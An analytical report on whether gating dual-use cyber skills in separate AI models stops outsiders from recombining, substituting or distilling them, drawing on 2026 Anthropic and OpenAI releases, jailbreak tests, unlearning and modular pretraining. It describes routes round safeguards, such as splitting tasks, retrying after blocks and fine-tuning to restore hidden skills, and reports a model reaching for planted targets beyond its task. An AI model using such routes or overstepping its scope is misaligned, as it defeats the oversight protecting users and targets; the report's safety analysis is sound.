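# Can splitting dual-use capabilities across separately gated AI models prevent their recombination?

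## The proposal and the assumptions it rests on

A dual-use capability can be used both to protect and to harm. To split such capabilities, a developer releases one artificial intelligence (AI) model to the public and keeps certain abilities behind a gate, meaning the checks that decide which users get access. In 2026 the practice centred on cybersecurity. Developers offered anyone a general model with its standard safeguards on, and reserved the strongest offensive skills for a specialist model, or a less restricted version of the general one, that only approved users could access.

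The arrangement fails if people without access to a gated model can get the same result another way. They might combine several models to rebuild the withheld capability (recombination), use a different model altogether (substitution), or train their own model on the outputs of a better one (distillation). A defence that stopped only recombination would achieve little, so any fair test has to cover all three routes.

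### Why the same skill serves both sides

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do things the program's makers never meant to allow, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Many break-ins and most repairs begin with someone finding a vulnerability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, that an ability which lets attackers discover flaws rapidly also lets defenders find and patch them first.

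The overlap goes beyond finding flaws. A security team may have to write a working exploit to learn whether a flaw is serious, and companies pay testers to break into their systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists exploit validation and security testing among the authorised work that the company's access programme for defenders supports.

The maintainer of a file-sharing program and a thief might both ask a model whether part of the program's code contains a flaw, and the correct answer is the same for both. A safeguard based only on the request must therefore help both or refuse both, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive safeguards of this kind hamper defenders. A gate is meant to avoid this problem by also taking into account who is asking.

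### Unable, unwilling and out of reach

An AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers first set the weights by pre-training the model on an enormous body of text and code. They then adjust them in smaller rounds of fine-tuning, which can sharpen a skill or change how the model responds. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers can also place classifiers around the finished model. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes these as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding. Refusal training, classifiers and monitoring together make up a model's safeguards.

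A model becomes an agent, which pursues a goal with little human help, when it is given tools such as a web browser and software that carries it through many steps. This software, called an agent framework, often lets the user choose the model. A finished system can also contain more than one model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, in which several models of different sizes work behind one chat window. Combining models is ordinary engineering, which matters for any attempt to keep their abilities separate.

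Many leading models run only on computers their developer controls. Users send requests and receive outputs, and the developer can monitor this traffic and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor or shut off copies on other people's machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such a release as one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take published weights back.

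A model may fail to help with a break-in for three reasons. It may be unable, because its weights do not hold the skill. It may be unwilling, in the loose sense that its weights hold the skill but its safeguards block its use. Or it may be out of reach, meaning that it could and would help, but the person asking cannot get past the gate that controls access to it.

A member of the public gets no help in any of these cases, but the cases differ once something goes wrong. Someone who gets around an unwilling model's safeguards gains the whole skill. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusal training and classifiers restrict outputs but leave the underlying capability intact. Someone who takes over an approved user's account gains a model that was out of reach, and a thief who copied its weights could then remove any remaining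 safeguards. None of these events would yield the skill from an unable model because, as Tse and colleagues write, a capability that a model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user".

A model's lack of a skill is also a limited safeguard. Tse and colleagues add that a model with gaps in its knowledge may still use hazardous information that someone gives it while it is running. A person with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power can also try to teach the model the missing skill, so Roland and colleagues expect a well-equipped adversary to recover part of it.

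### Three ways to split

The easiest way to split capabilities is to keep one set of weights and vary the safeguards around it. Anthropic, for example, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for approved users of Mythos. This kind of split restricts who may use a capability but doesn't remove it from the general model, so a person who got past that model's safeguards would not need a second model or have to recombine anything.

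A developer can instead train the general model further to make a derived specialist. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber this way, training its general model GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse fewer sensitive requests and to do certain cybersecurity tasks better. Only the second change adds capability, since refusing less exposes skills the general model already has. Gating a derived specialist therefore withholds more or less capability from the public depending on the mix of the two changes, and a specialist that mostly refuses less comes close to a split by safeguards alone.

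In the most thorough version, the general model never acquires the skill, because the developer filters the sensitive material out of its training data and leaves it in for the specialist. This is the strictest form of capability removal and the only one of these arrangements in which the general model lacks the skill. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models for different users a gold standard for access control. They also say it is rarely practical, because a developer that wants to offer ten different combinations of abilities has to train and run ten models, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest ones. One cheaper approach trains a single base model on filtered data and then fine-tunes a branch for each sensitive field. Another, modular pretraining, is their own proposal and aims to confine each sensitive skill to a detachable part of one network.

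### Least privilege and compartments

The proposal draws on least privilege, the principle that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The principle is much older than AI models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among the design principles for shared computers and gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent needs to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent also needs the full passenger list for a flight. Withholding that list from the reservation agent limits the damage from an error or breach of trust at the booking desk, and leaves fewer people to investigate if a list goes missing. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, still defines the principle in nearly the same terms.

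Compartmentalisation applies similar thinking to secrets. NIST's glossary defines it as a grouping of information used to control access more finely than security classification alone allows. An official with a Top Secret clearance may still have no right to read a particular Top Secret file. The Department of Commerce's *Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI)* lists what a person needs beyond the clearance to see information about intelligence sources and methods: a need to know, approval from a separate granting agency and another signed nondisclosure agreement.

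Roland and colleagues appeal directly to least privilege when they argue for giving different users models with different abilities. A 2025 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, coined a related term in cybersecurity, "differential access", for a strategy of tilting the balance toward defenders.

The analogy with older forms of security holds up to a point, but it fails in at least two places. One is the flow of information between compartments. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "complete isolation" only for systems where no information or control can pass between compartments. Separately gated AI models are not isolated in this sense, because a user can carry one model's output to another. In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder discuss ways to control information after its release, and they found that computer systems that attempted this were rare and incomplete.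 A developer that sells a model's outputs has much the same difficulty controlling them once they leave its servers.

The other problem is that a skill can appear elsewhere without a leak, because another developer can train a model that has it. By contrast, a file stays secret if one agency holds the only copy and nobody takes it out.

### The argument in six premises

Stated in full, the case for splitting runs as follows:

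1. Developers can separate the offensive skill from general skill.
2. Nobody can combine the general models, with each other or with outside models, to rebuild what the split withheld.
3. No outside model can take the place of the gated one.
4. Nobody can copy the skill by training another model on outputs.
5. The gate admits the right people and keeps out the rest.
6. All of this holds for long enough to matter.

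If all six are true, people outside the gate do not obtain the withheld capability, at least for a time that makes a difference.

Skills are entangled when they overlap so much that a developer cannot remove one and keep the other. The more entangled a harmful skill is with useful ones, the harder it is to separate them. A model that can read code well enough to repair it may also be able to attack it. The three kinds of split have different requirements. Building a general model that never acquires the harmful skill requires dividing the model's abilities themselves. Splitting by safeguards requires only that the safeguards can distinguish sensitive requests from ordinary ones. This is easier, although the example of the maintainer and the thief suggests that it is still difficult.

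A developer also has more control over some of these premises than others. It chooses its training data and designs its gate, but it cannot control what its competitors publish, so it has little influence over whether a substitute exists. It has partial control over recombination and copying. Saltzer and Schroeder hold that a secure system must check every access to every object, but a developer can check only the requests that reach its own models. If someone spreads the work over three companies and a downloaded model, each company sees only a fragment of it.

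The argument needs all six premises to hold, so it is more fragile than any one of them. If each were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all six holding would be about 53 per cent (0.9^6). They are not independent, however, because a capable open-weight model would provide both a ready substitute and a strong partner for recombination, and would give an attacker less reason to try copying or getting through the gate.

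### Marginal risk

A gate's value depends partly on whether a substitute exists for what it restricts. The usual measure of this is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what is possible with everything already available. For example, a model that explains how to restore a home router's factory password adds almost no risk if the manufacturer prints the same steps in the manual, even if the explanation would be useful to a burglar.

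*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned this comparison into a framework for judging openly released models. Tse and colleagues apply it to argue that an open model adds minimal risk where it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. The reasoning is sound, though it suits companies that publish weights, including Z.AI, which helped write their document. It also applies to gates. If outsiders can already get an equivalent capability elsewhere, whether the gate is open or shut makes little difference to the harm.

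The measure's weakness is that its baseline moves, because each release becomes part of what is "already available" when the next one is judged. Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases can add up to a large one. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5 per cent, the total rises by about 63 per cent, though no single release looks like the cause.

### What "prevent" can mean

Preventing recombination might mean stopping it, making it harder or delaying it, and people who disagree about splitting sometimes mean different things by "preventing".

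In the strictest sense, preventing recombination means stopping it entirely. Saltzer and Schroeder call the goal of preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because the designer has to show that no possible threat has been overlooked. Failed attempts at recombination cannot prove the claim, however many there are, because one untried route that works would refute it. Developers do not generally promise this much. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every general method of bypassing its safeguards, and aims to make those that remain slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

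Prevention in this sense means increasing the effort an attacker needs, and whether the increase is enough depends on the attacker's resources. Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to get around a protection its work factor. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second exhausts them in under half a second. They add that the work factor of many protections can't be calculated this way, because attackers defeat them by finding a design mistake, and how long that takes is very difficult to estimate. Most safeguards on AI models are of this kind.

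Delay is an even less demanding goal. OpenAI describes a narrowing window for defenders to prepare, and wants them to have advanced models before attackers deploy offensive AI at scale. On this view, a gate can serve its purpose even if everyone expects it to fail eventually.

Whether a split succeeds depends on its goal. Suppose a freely downloadable model with the same skill appears nine months after the gated one. If the goal was to stop misuse, the split failed. If it was to make misuse harder, the split arguably worked for those nine months against attackers who lacked the resources for another route. If it was to delay misuse, the split may have succeeded, depending on how many systems defenders repaired in that time.

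## How cyber access was divided between models in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each sold the public a general model with offensive cyber skills and relied on safeguards to block their use. Anthropic offered approved users the same weights with fewer safeguards, while OpenAI also trained specialized models for them, derived from its general model. How much each company's access restrictions withheld from the public depends on what its general model could already do. Both companies published test results that allow a rough estimate.

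### Anthropic's one model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, under a programme named Project Glasswing, but released no public version. Anthropic said it hoped to offer that level of skill to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. It released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

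That public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5. Fable's users get the full model for most work, but classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards, and at launch only Glasswing partners could use it for security work. US export controls made both models unavailable for part of June, and Fable returned with an additional classifier, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

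Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage cyber check. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the conversation continues. Anthropic weighted the training data for this system toward long agentic tasks, because those make widespread abuse possible.

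This kind of split can be changed without training a new model, so Roland and colleagues' objection to the cost of separate training doesn't apply. For example, Anthropic planned another configuration for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on. The drawback is that every configuration contains every skill. Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is therefore misleading, because Fable has cyber capabilities but classifiers block their use.

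Anthropic reports that the classifiers intervene in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, so ordinary customers rarely run into the split. Some interventions are mistakes, because Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of caution. The figure is weak evidence of how reliably the classifiers catch attacks.

The ExploitBench benchmark is a better guide. It is built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and grades a model on 16 steps from reaching the faulty code to running commands of the attacker's choice. The classifiers flagged 407 of Fable's 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block outright instead of handing over to Opus, Fable made no progress on its cyber evaluations. However, nobody in those evaluations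 was trying to evade the safeguards, which a real attacker would do.

Anthropic separately tested evasion with an automated attacker that could start again after a block and divide its task into smaller pieces. Anthropic reports that the attacker completed 5 per cent of a set of short offensive tasks using Fable, compared with 57 per cent using Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards and 73 per cent using the older Opus 4.7. Human testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got Fable to answer single offensive questions within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, but they could not reliably get a complete one before the launch.

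Anthropic chose tasks that an earlier generation of models could usually complete, so an outsider who failed with Fable would often have succeeded, with the same persistence, using Opus 4.8, the model Fable falls back on. Fable's stricter safeguards therefore restrict access only to the skill that Fable has beyond Opus 4.8.

### What the fallback withholds

Anthropic concludes that Fable gives its users no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, meaning no help that they could not get from the older model. If so, the gate around Mythos 5 withholds the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic measured that difference on several tests:

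| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description of it | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | Find an unspecified flaw that crashes a program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz, serious result | Turn such a flaw into control over what the program writes to memory, or better | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Complete as many as possible of the 16 steps toward a full exploit of V8 | 78% | 40% |
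| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into a complete working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 outperforms Opus 4.8 by a wider margin as the task gets closer to a working exploit. It is about 7 per cent better at reproducing a flaw that someone has described, and about ten times better at producing a complete Firefox exploit. Fable's users therefore keep much of the ability to find flaws and mainly lose the ability to exploit them.

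The Firefox test leaves out the browser's process sandbox and other layers of defence, so a success there is not a successful attack on somebody's computer. Opus 4.8 often gained some control over the program without turning it into a full exploit. An expert might be able to finish that work by hand, in which case the fallback denies an expert less than it denies a novice. But Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so Fable's users may get less from it than its scores suggest.

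Anthropic later moved the public boundary closer to this division between finding and exploiting. It gave Claude Opus 5, a newer general model, the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic says they permit some vulnerability work on source code. Anthropic has since told all users of its general models that they can look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but that malware analysis and exploit validation may still trigger the classifiers. The restriction to users' own code is hard to enforce, because a classifier can't determine from published code whether the user wrote it.

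Opus 5 also raised the level of cyber skill in Anthropic's less restricted models. It surpassed Opus 4.8, although it remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploitation. Anthropic did not train it specifically for cyber tasks and attributes its cyber skill to general improvement. A developer can thus unintentionally narrow the gap between its gated and ungated models by improving the ungated ones' general capabilities.

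### OpenAI's specialists and the two tiers of Daybreak

Before the summer, OpenAI was already restricting cyber access through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which offered approved users GPT-5.4-Cyber and then GPT-5.5-Cyber, specialist versions of its general models. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August.

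On 10 August OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme for defenders into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders, whose work includes code review, malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red requires a separate approval and gives access to specialist models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. Users approved for Red are approved for the tier rather than for a particular model, and OpenAI can replace the models in it, because its *Daybreak Red* page for developers uses a single name for the company's most advanced specialist models.

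The two tiers correspond to two layers of safeguards. Blue removes the classifiers around Sol but leaves the refusals OpenAI trained into it. Red replaces Sol with a model that has fewer trained refusals and some additional skill.

OpenAI measured the effect on refusals with an internal test of advanced requests, including developing exploit chains and bypassing logins. Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent through Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 per cent. Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference for these requests because Sol itself still refused. Blue instead helps with more ordinary defensive work that the outer safeguards had been blocking by mistake.

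### Permission and skill in GPT-5.6-Cyber

A completion rate measures whether a model responds, regardless of whether the response is useful. OpenAI also reported four comparisons of what the models can do, and the specialist beat Sol in two of them. If the specialist's main advantage were skill, it should have had a clear lead on these tests.

The specialist model did better than Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. It also did better on an internal test of finding new vulnerabilities in open-source software and judging their severity, which OpenAI attributes to the model's specialised training. Sol did better on another internal test, which combined finding vulnerabilities with writing them up. OpenAI attributes this to the specialist sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports, so the result is weak evidence about its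 offensive ability.

The ExploitBench result is harder to explain away. OpenAI considers this benchmark more difficult than ExploitGym because more of the browser's defences stay on and the agent gets less information about the flaw. With the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol with Blue access performed best and used fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The gap between the two models narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit to 600.

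In the completion test, Sol with Blue access refused 98 per cent of the advanced requests. With the same access, it beat the specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, at a demanding exploit-writing task, so its refusals evidently did not come from a general lack of skill. This is the clearest published evidence that the gate around GPT-5.6-Cyber mostly separates the models by what they are permitted to do, and that the publicly sold model has much of the skill.

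There is a reasonable case against this reading, because practical results matter more to a defender than benchmark scores. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown vulnerabilities and develop chains of exploits. Its researchers used the model to discover two previously unknown flaws in V8 that worked together, as well as more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do in weeks of on-and-off attempts.

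They don't show how much the specialised training contributed, however, because OpenAI did not report giving Sol the same assignments. Atkinson compares the specialist with "earlier models", and he also credits its fewer unnecessary refusals. The benchmark wins don't isolate the effect of training either. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level, and the specialist tends to reason at greater length, so some of its advantage may come from using more computation on each problem. Longer reasoning could also explain why it gained ground on ExploitBench when it had more turns.

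OpenAI's own risk rating suggests that specialization added a modest amount of skill. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying dangerous capabilities, has a High level and a more serious Critical level. OpenAI rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High. It found that GPT-5.6-Cyber had improved on some of the tasks it was trained for, but not enough to reach Critical.

This evidence suggests that the specialised training improved performance on particular tasks, but the large and consistent difference between the models was in which requests they refused. That weakens the first premise of the case for splitting, that developers can separate offensive skill from general skill. OpenAI separated only the permission to use the skill and a layer of extra training, so someone who got past Sol's refusals would have most of what the Red tier protects without combining Sol with anything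 else.

### Astra, a general model at the Critical level

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, it had already delayed its next general model, Astra, after safety testing suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level.

A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

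Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. A perfect score on a public benchmark may partly reflect contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions were in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities, all disclosed between June and August 2026. On this set, Astra managed to run its own code much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit. Because the second set is newer, memorised solutions are unlikely to explain Astra's lead. The results don't show whether Astra would also get a perfect score on new problems, since OpenAI says only that its success rate on the second set was much higher than Sol's.

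Experts then examined Astra's performance against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built one chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. These findings are more directly relevant to the threshold than the benchmarks, because they involved unknown flaws in well-defended software.

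OpenAI released Astra to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 24 days after launching GPT-5.6-Cyber. By OpenAI's own scale, the publicly available model now had more dangerous capabilities than the specialist model in the restricted tier. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, safeguards restricted access to the model's Critical capability.

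OpenAI relied more on the model's own refusals than it had before. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests of the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in ordinary use, so the results measure only one layer of protection. The fixed set of prompts also puts Sol at a disadvantage because it came from automated attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models. But OpenAI had kept the attacker that produced half of those prompts out of Astra's training, so Astra's high refusal rates on that half are not due entirely to training against the same attacker.

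An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures may draw attention to an account, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers account for repetition by counting the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. Astra also improved on earlier models in these tests.

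The model's refusals also vary with the account. OpenAI trained Astra to decline a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The same weights can therefore respond differently to a flagged account, an ordinary customer and an approved defender. This still divides permission, but some of the division is now trained into the model, whereas earlier arrangements relied more heavily on classifiers outside it.

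### The arrangements by December 2026

In November, OpenAI again derived a specialist model from its general one. It introduced GPT-6 Cyber on the 5th, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes as a version of Astra. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. OpenAI also updated its general model to GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

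OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement places unusual emphasis on keeping the specialist within the scope that researchers set for it. Checking users does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions, and OpenAI had evidence of that problem. In one test, tempting targets were planted in the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never tried. An approved user with honest intentions could still cause damage with a permissive specialist that behaved as Sol did.

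Anthropic meanwhile stopped reserving its gate for a single model. It had announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it would widen its Cyber Verification Program, which already gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, and that access to Mythos-class models would follow. Since October the programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out:

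- Defense Access is open to organisations and individuals. It covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether vulnerabilities are real.
- Red Team Access admits organisations only, with up to 75 users each, for authorised break-in tests and exploit development.
- Specialized Access allows up to 25 users per organisation, for authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government.

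Every tier includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the tiers differ in their safeguards. Someone with Defense Access may be using the same version of Mythos as someone with Red Team Access, but with different permissions. Some uses are forbidden in all three tiers, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic.

Anthropic also restricts what approved users may pass on. A security firm needs further approval to use its access on a client's behalf. Under the managed-service arrangement, the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. These rules address the flow of information between compartments, which Saltzer and Schroeder found computer systems rarely controlled. However, the rules depend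 on the firm's compliance. A firm that breaks them can lose its access, but this does not recover output it has already shared.

The current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, follows the June pattern. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with Fable available to everyone and Mythos to organisations that apply through Anthropic's verification programmes. The two score similarly outside the restricted areas. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos, and attributes the difference to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards.

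A table on the same page lists cybersecurity scores for several models. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent and GPT-6 Cyber 61 per cent, but each developer's scores come from a different set of tasks, so the two specialist models can't be ranked by these scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appears in the table without a cybersecurity score.

Comparisons among Anthropic's own models are more useful. Claude Opus 5.5, which is publicly available with safeguards, scored 67.6 per cent on CyScenarioBench when Anthropic tested it without them. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to a small set of vetted organisations, scored 61.7 per cent. On a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 per cent. As with Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a newer general model had overtaken an older gated one, at least on these tests. A developer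 that wants to keep a given level of skill gated therefore has to restrict that skill in every general model that acquires it.

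## Whether offensive skill can be separated from general skill

The gated products of 2026 mostly separated permissions rather than skills, but a developer could instead try to build a general model that lacks offensive skill. Researchers have tested how feasible this is by comparing models that never encountered a sensitive subject with models that learned it, and with models whose developers later tried to remove it through further training. Most of these experiments concern biology. The most informative comparison for offensive cyber skill comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that removed security material from part of a large model's training.

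### Why refusal and unlearning leave a skill in place

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to improve its predictions of the next fragment of text. Predicting the next line of a program takes some understanding of what the program does, so the weights gradually come to encode that understanding. Refusal training comes later, uses much less data, and rewards any small change to the weights that makes the model refuse certain requests, so the model can learn to refuse them without losing the skill needed to fulfill them.

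*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. A little more fine-tuning on a related task can then bring back a hidden ability. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this account because its refusals hid a strong exploit-writing skill.

Unlearning targets the skill itself by training a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while still doing well on everything else. One method, maximum-entropy unlearning, trains the model to spread its predictions on that subject as evenly as possible, which amounts to guessing. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal activity that harmful examples produce. Either method can make a model look ignorant of the subject in an ordinary test.

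A harder test is to retrain the model on a sample of the missing subject and see how quickly the ability returns. If very little training restores it, the weights probably held it all along. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards designed to survive such tampering consistently failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. In their own experiments, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia text unrelated to the sensitive subject. A company that adapted such a model for an honest purpose could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

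*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a wider set of studies that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. This is the main argument for keeping it out of the training data, since an attacker then has to teach the model the subject from scratch, which takes more data and training.

### Confining a subject to one module

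In July 2026, Roland and colleagues proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a form of modular pretraining. It needs only one training run, which avoids training a separate filtered model for every combination of abilities.

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has a part that relates words to one another, followed by a part called the MLP block that processes the result. GRAM keeps a large MLP block as a core that is always on. Beside it, GRAM adds several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The output of this part of the layer is a sum:

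h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in), for i = 1 to N

h_in is the list of numbers entering the block, and h_out is the list leaving it. E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each mᵢ is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. When the cybersecurity module's switch is 0, its term drops out of the sum and the core works without it.

The training has to make sure that knowledge of a subject ends up in that subject's module. In the main experiment it worked like this:

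1. Each batch of training text carries a label, either "core" or the name of a sensitive subject.
2. For a core batch, the core runs and training updates it. In about a fifth of these batches, one randomly selected module also runs and receives updates, so that the core learns to work whether or not a module is on.
3. For a batch on a sensitive subject, the core and that subject's module run together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core only about half the time.
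4. When people use the finished model, the developer sets the switches to match what each user may access.

Knowledge specific to a subject collects in its module because that is the only module that learns from batches on the subject. Many large models use a similar-looking design called a mixture of experts, but the network learns for itself which parts to use for which text. Those parts don't reliably correspond to subjects, so a developer can't find a hacking expert among them and switch it off.

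Switching four modules on or off gives 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations of one network. The switches are settings on the developer's computers that the model doesn't control, so rewording a request cannot turn a module on. This is an advantage over refusal training and classifiers, which the right input can defeat. The advantage disappears if an outsider obtains the complete weights, because they can then turn on the modules themselves. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised one module's contribution from zero to full, the model's performance on that module's subject returned to its normal level. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would have to delete the sensitive modules first.

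### How to read the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measured success by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Losses on different subjects are hard to compare directly, so they converted each one into an amount of training. Their yardstick is a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data, and L(s) is the baseline's loss on a subject after s training steps. The inverse, L⁻¹, turns a loss back into the number of steps the baseline needed to reach it. The compute ratio (CR) is then:

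CR = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers falls to 2.4 at step 6,000. If another model with its virology module switched off also has a loss of 2.4, its compute ratio is 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.60. This means it predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 60 per cent of its training.

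A ratio of 0.60 does not mean the model keeps 60 per cent of the skill, because loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later. A model at 60 per cent of its training may already predict text almost as well as it ever will. Ratios near zero are unrealistic because a model trained on no virology papers still learns English grammar and whatever biology appears on the general web, which is enough to predict much of a virology paper. The ratio that filtering achieves is a better reference point than zero, because it shows what remains when a model is trained without the subject's own data.

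Roland and colleagues first tried the method on about two million short children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They treated four of the topics, including alien encounters, as if they were sensitive. The models were tiny, with 26 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The compute ratios were:

| Method | Other stories | Sensitive topic kept | Sensitive topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
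|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Maximum-entropy unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering on every measure. Unlearning looked only somewhat worse until the researchers retrained the models on a small sample of the removed topics. Its ratio then rose to 0.98, almost the level of a model that had never unlearned anything. Filtered models also improved with retraining, because they were learning the topic for the first time, but they stayed further below that level.

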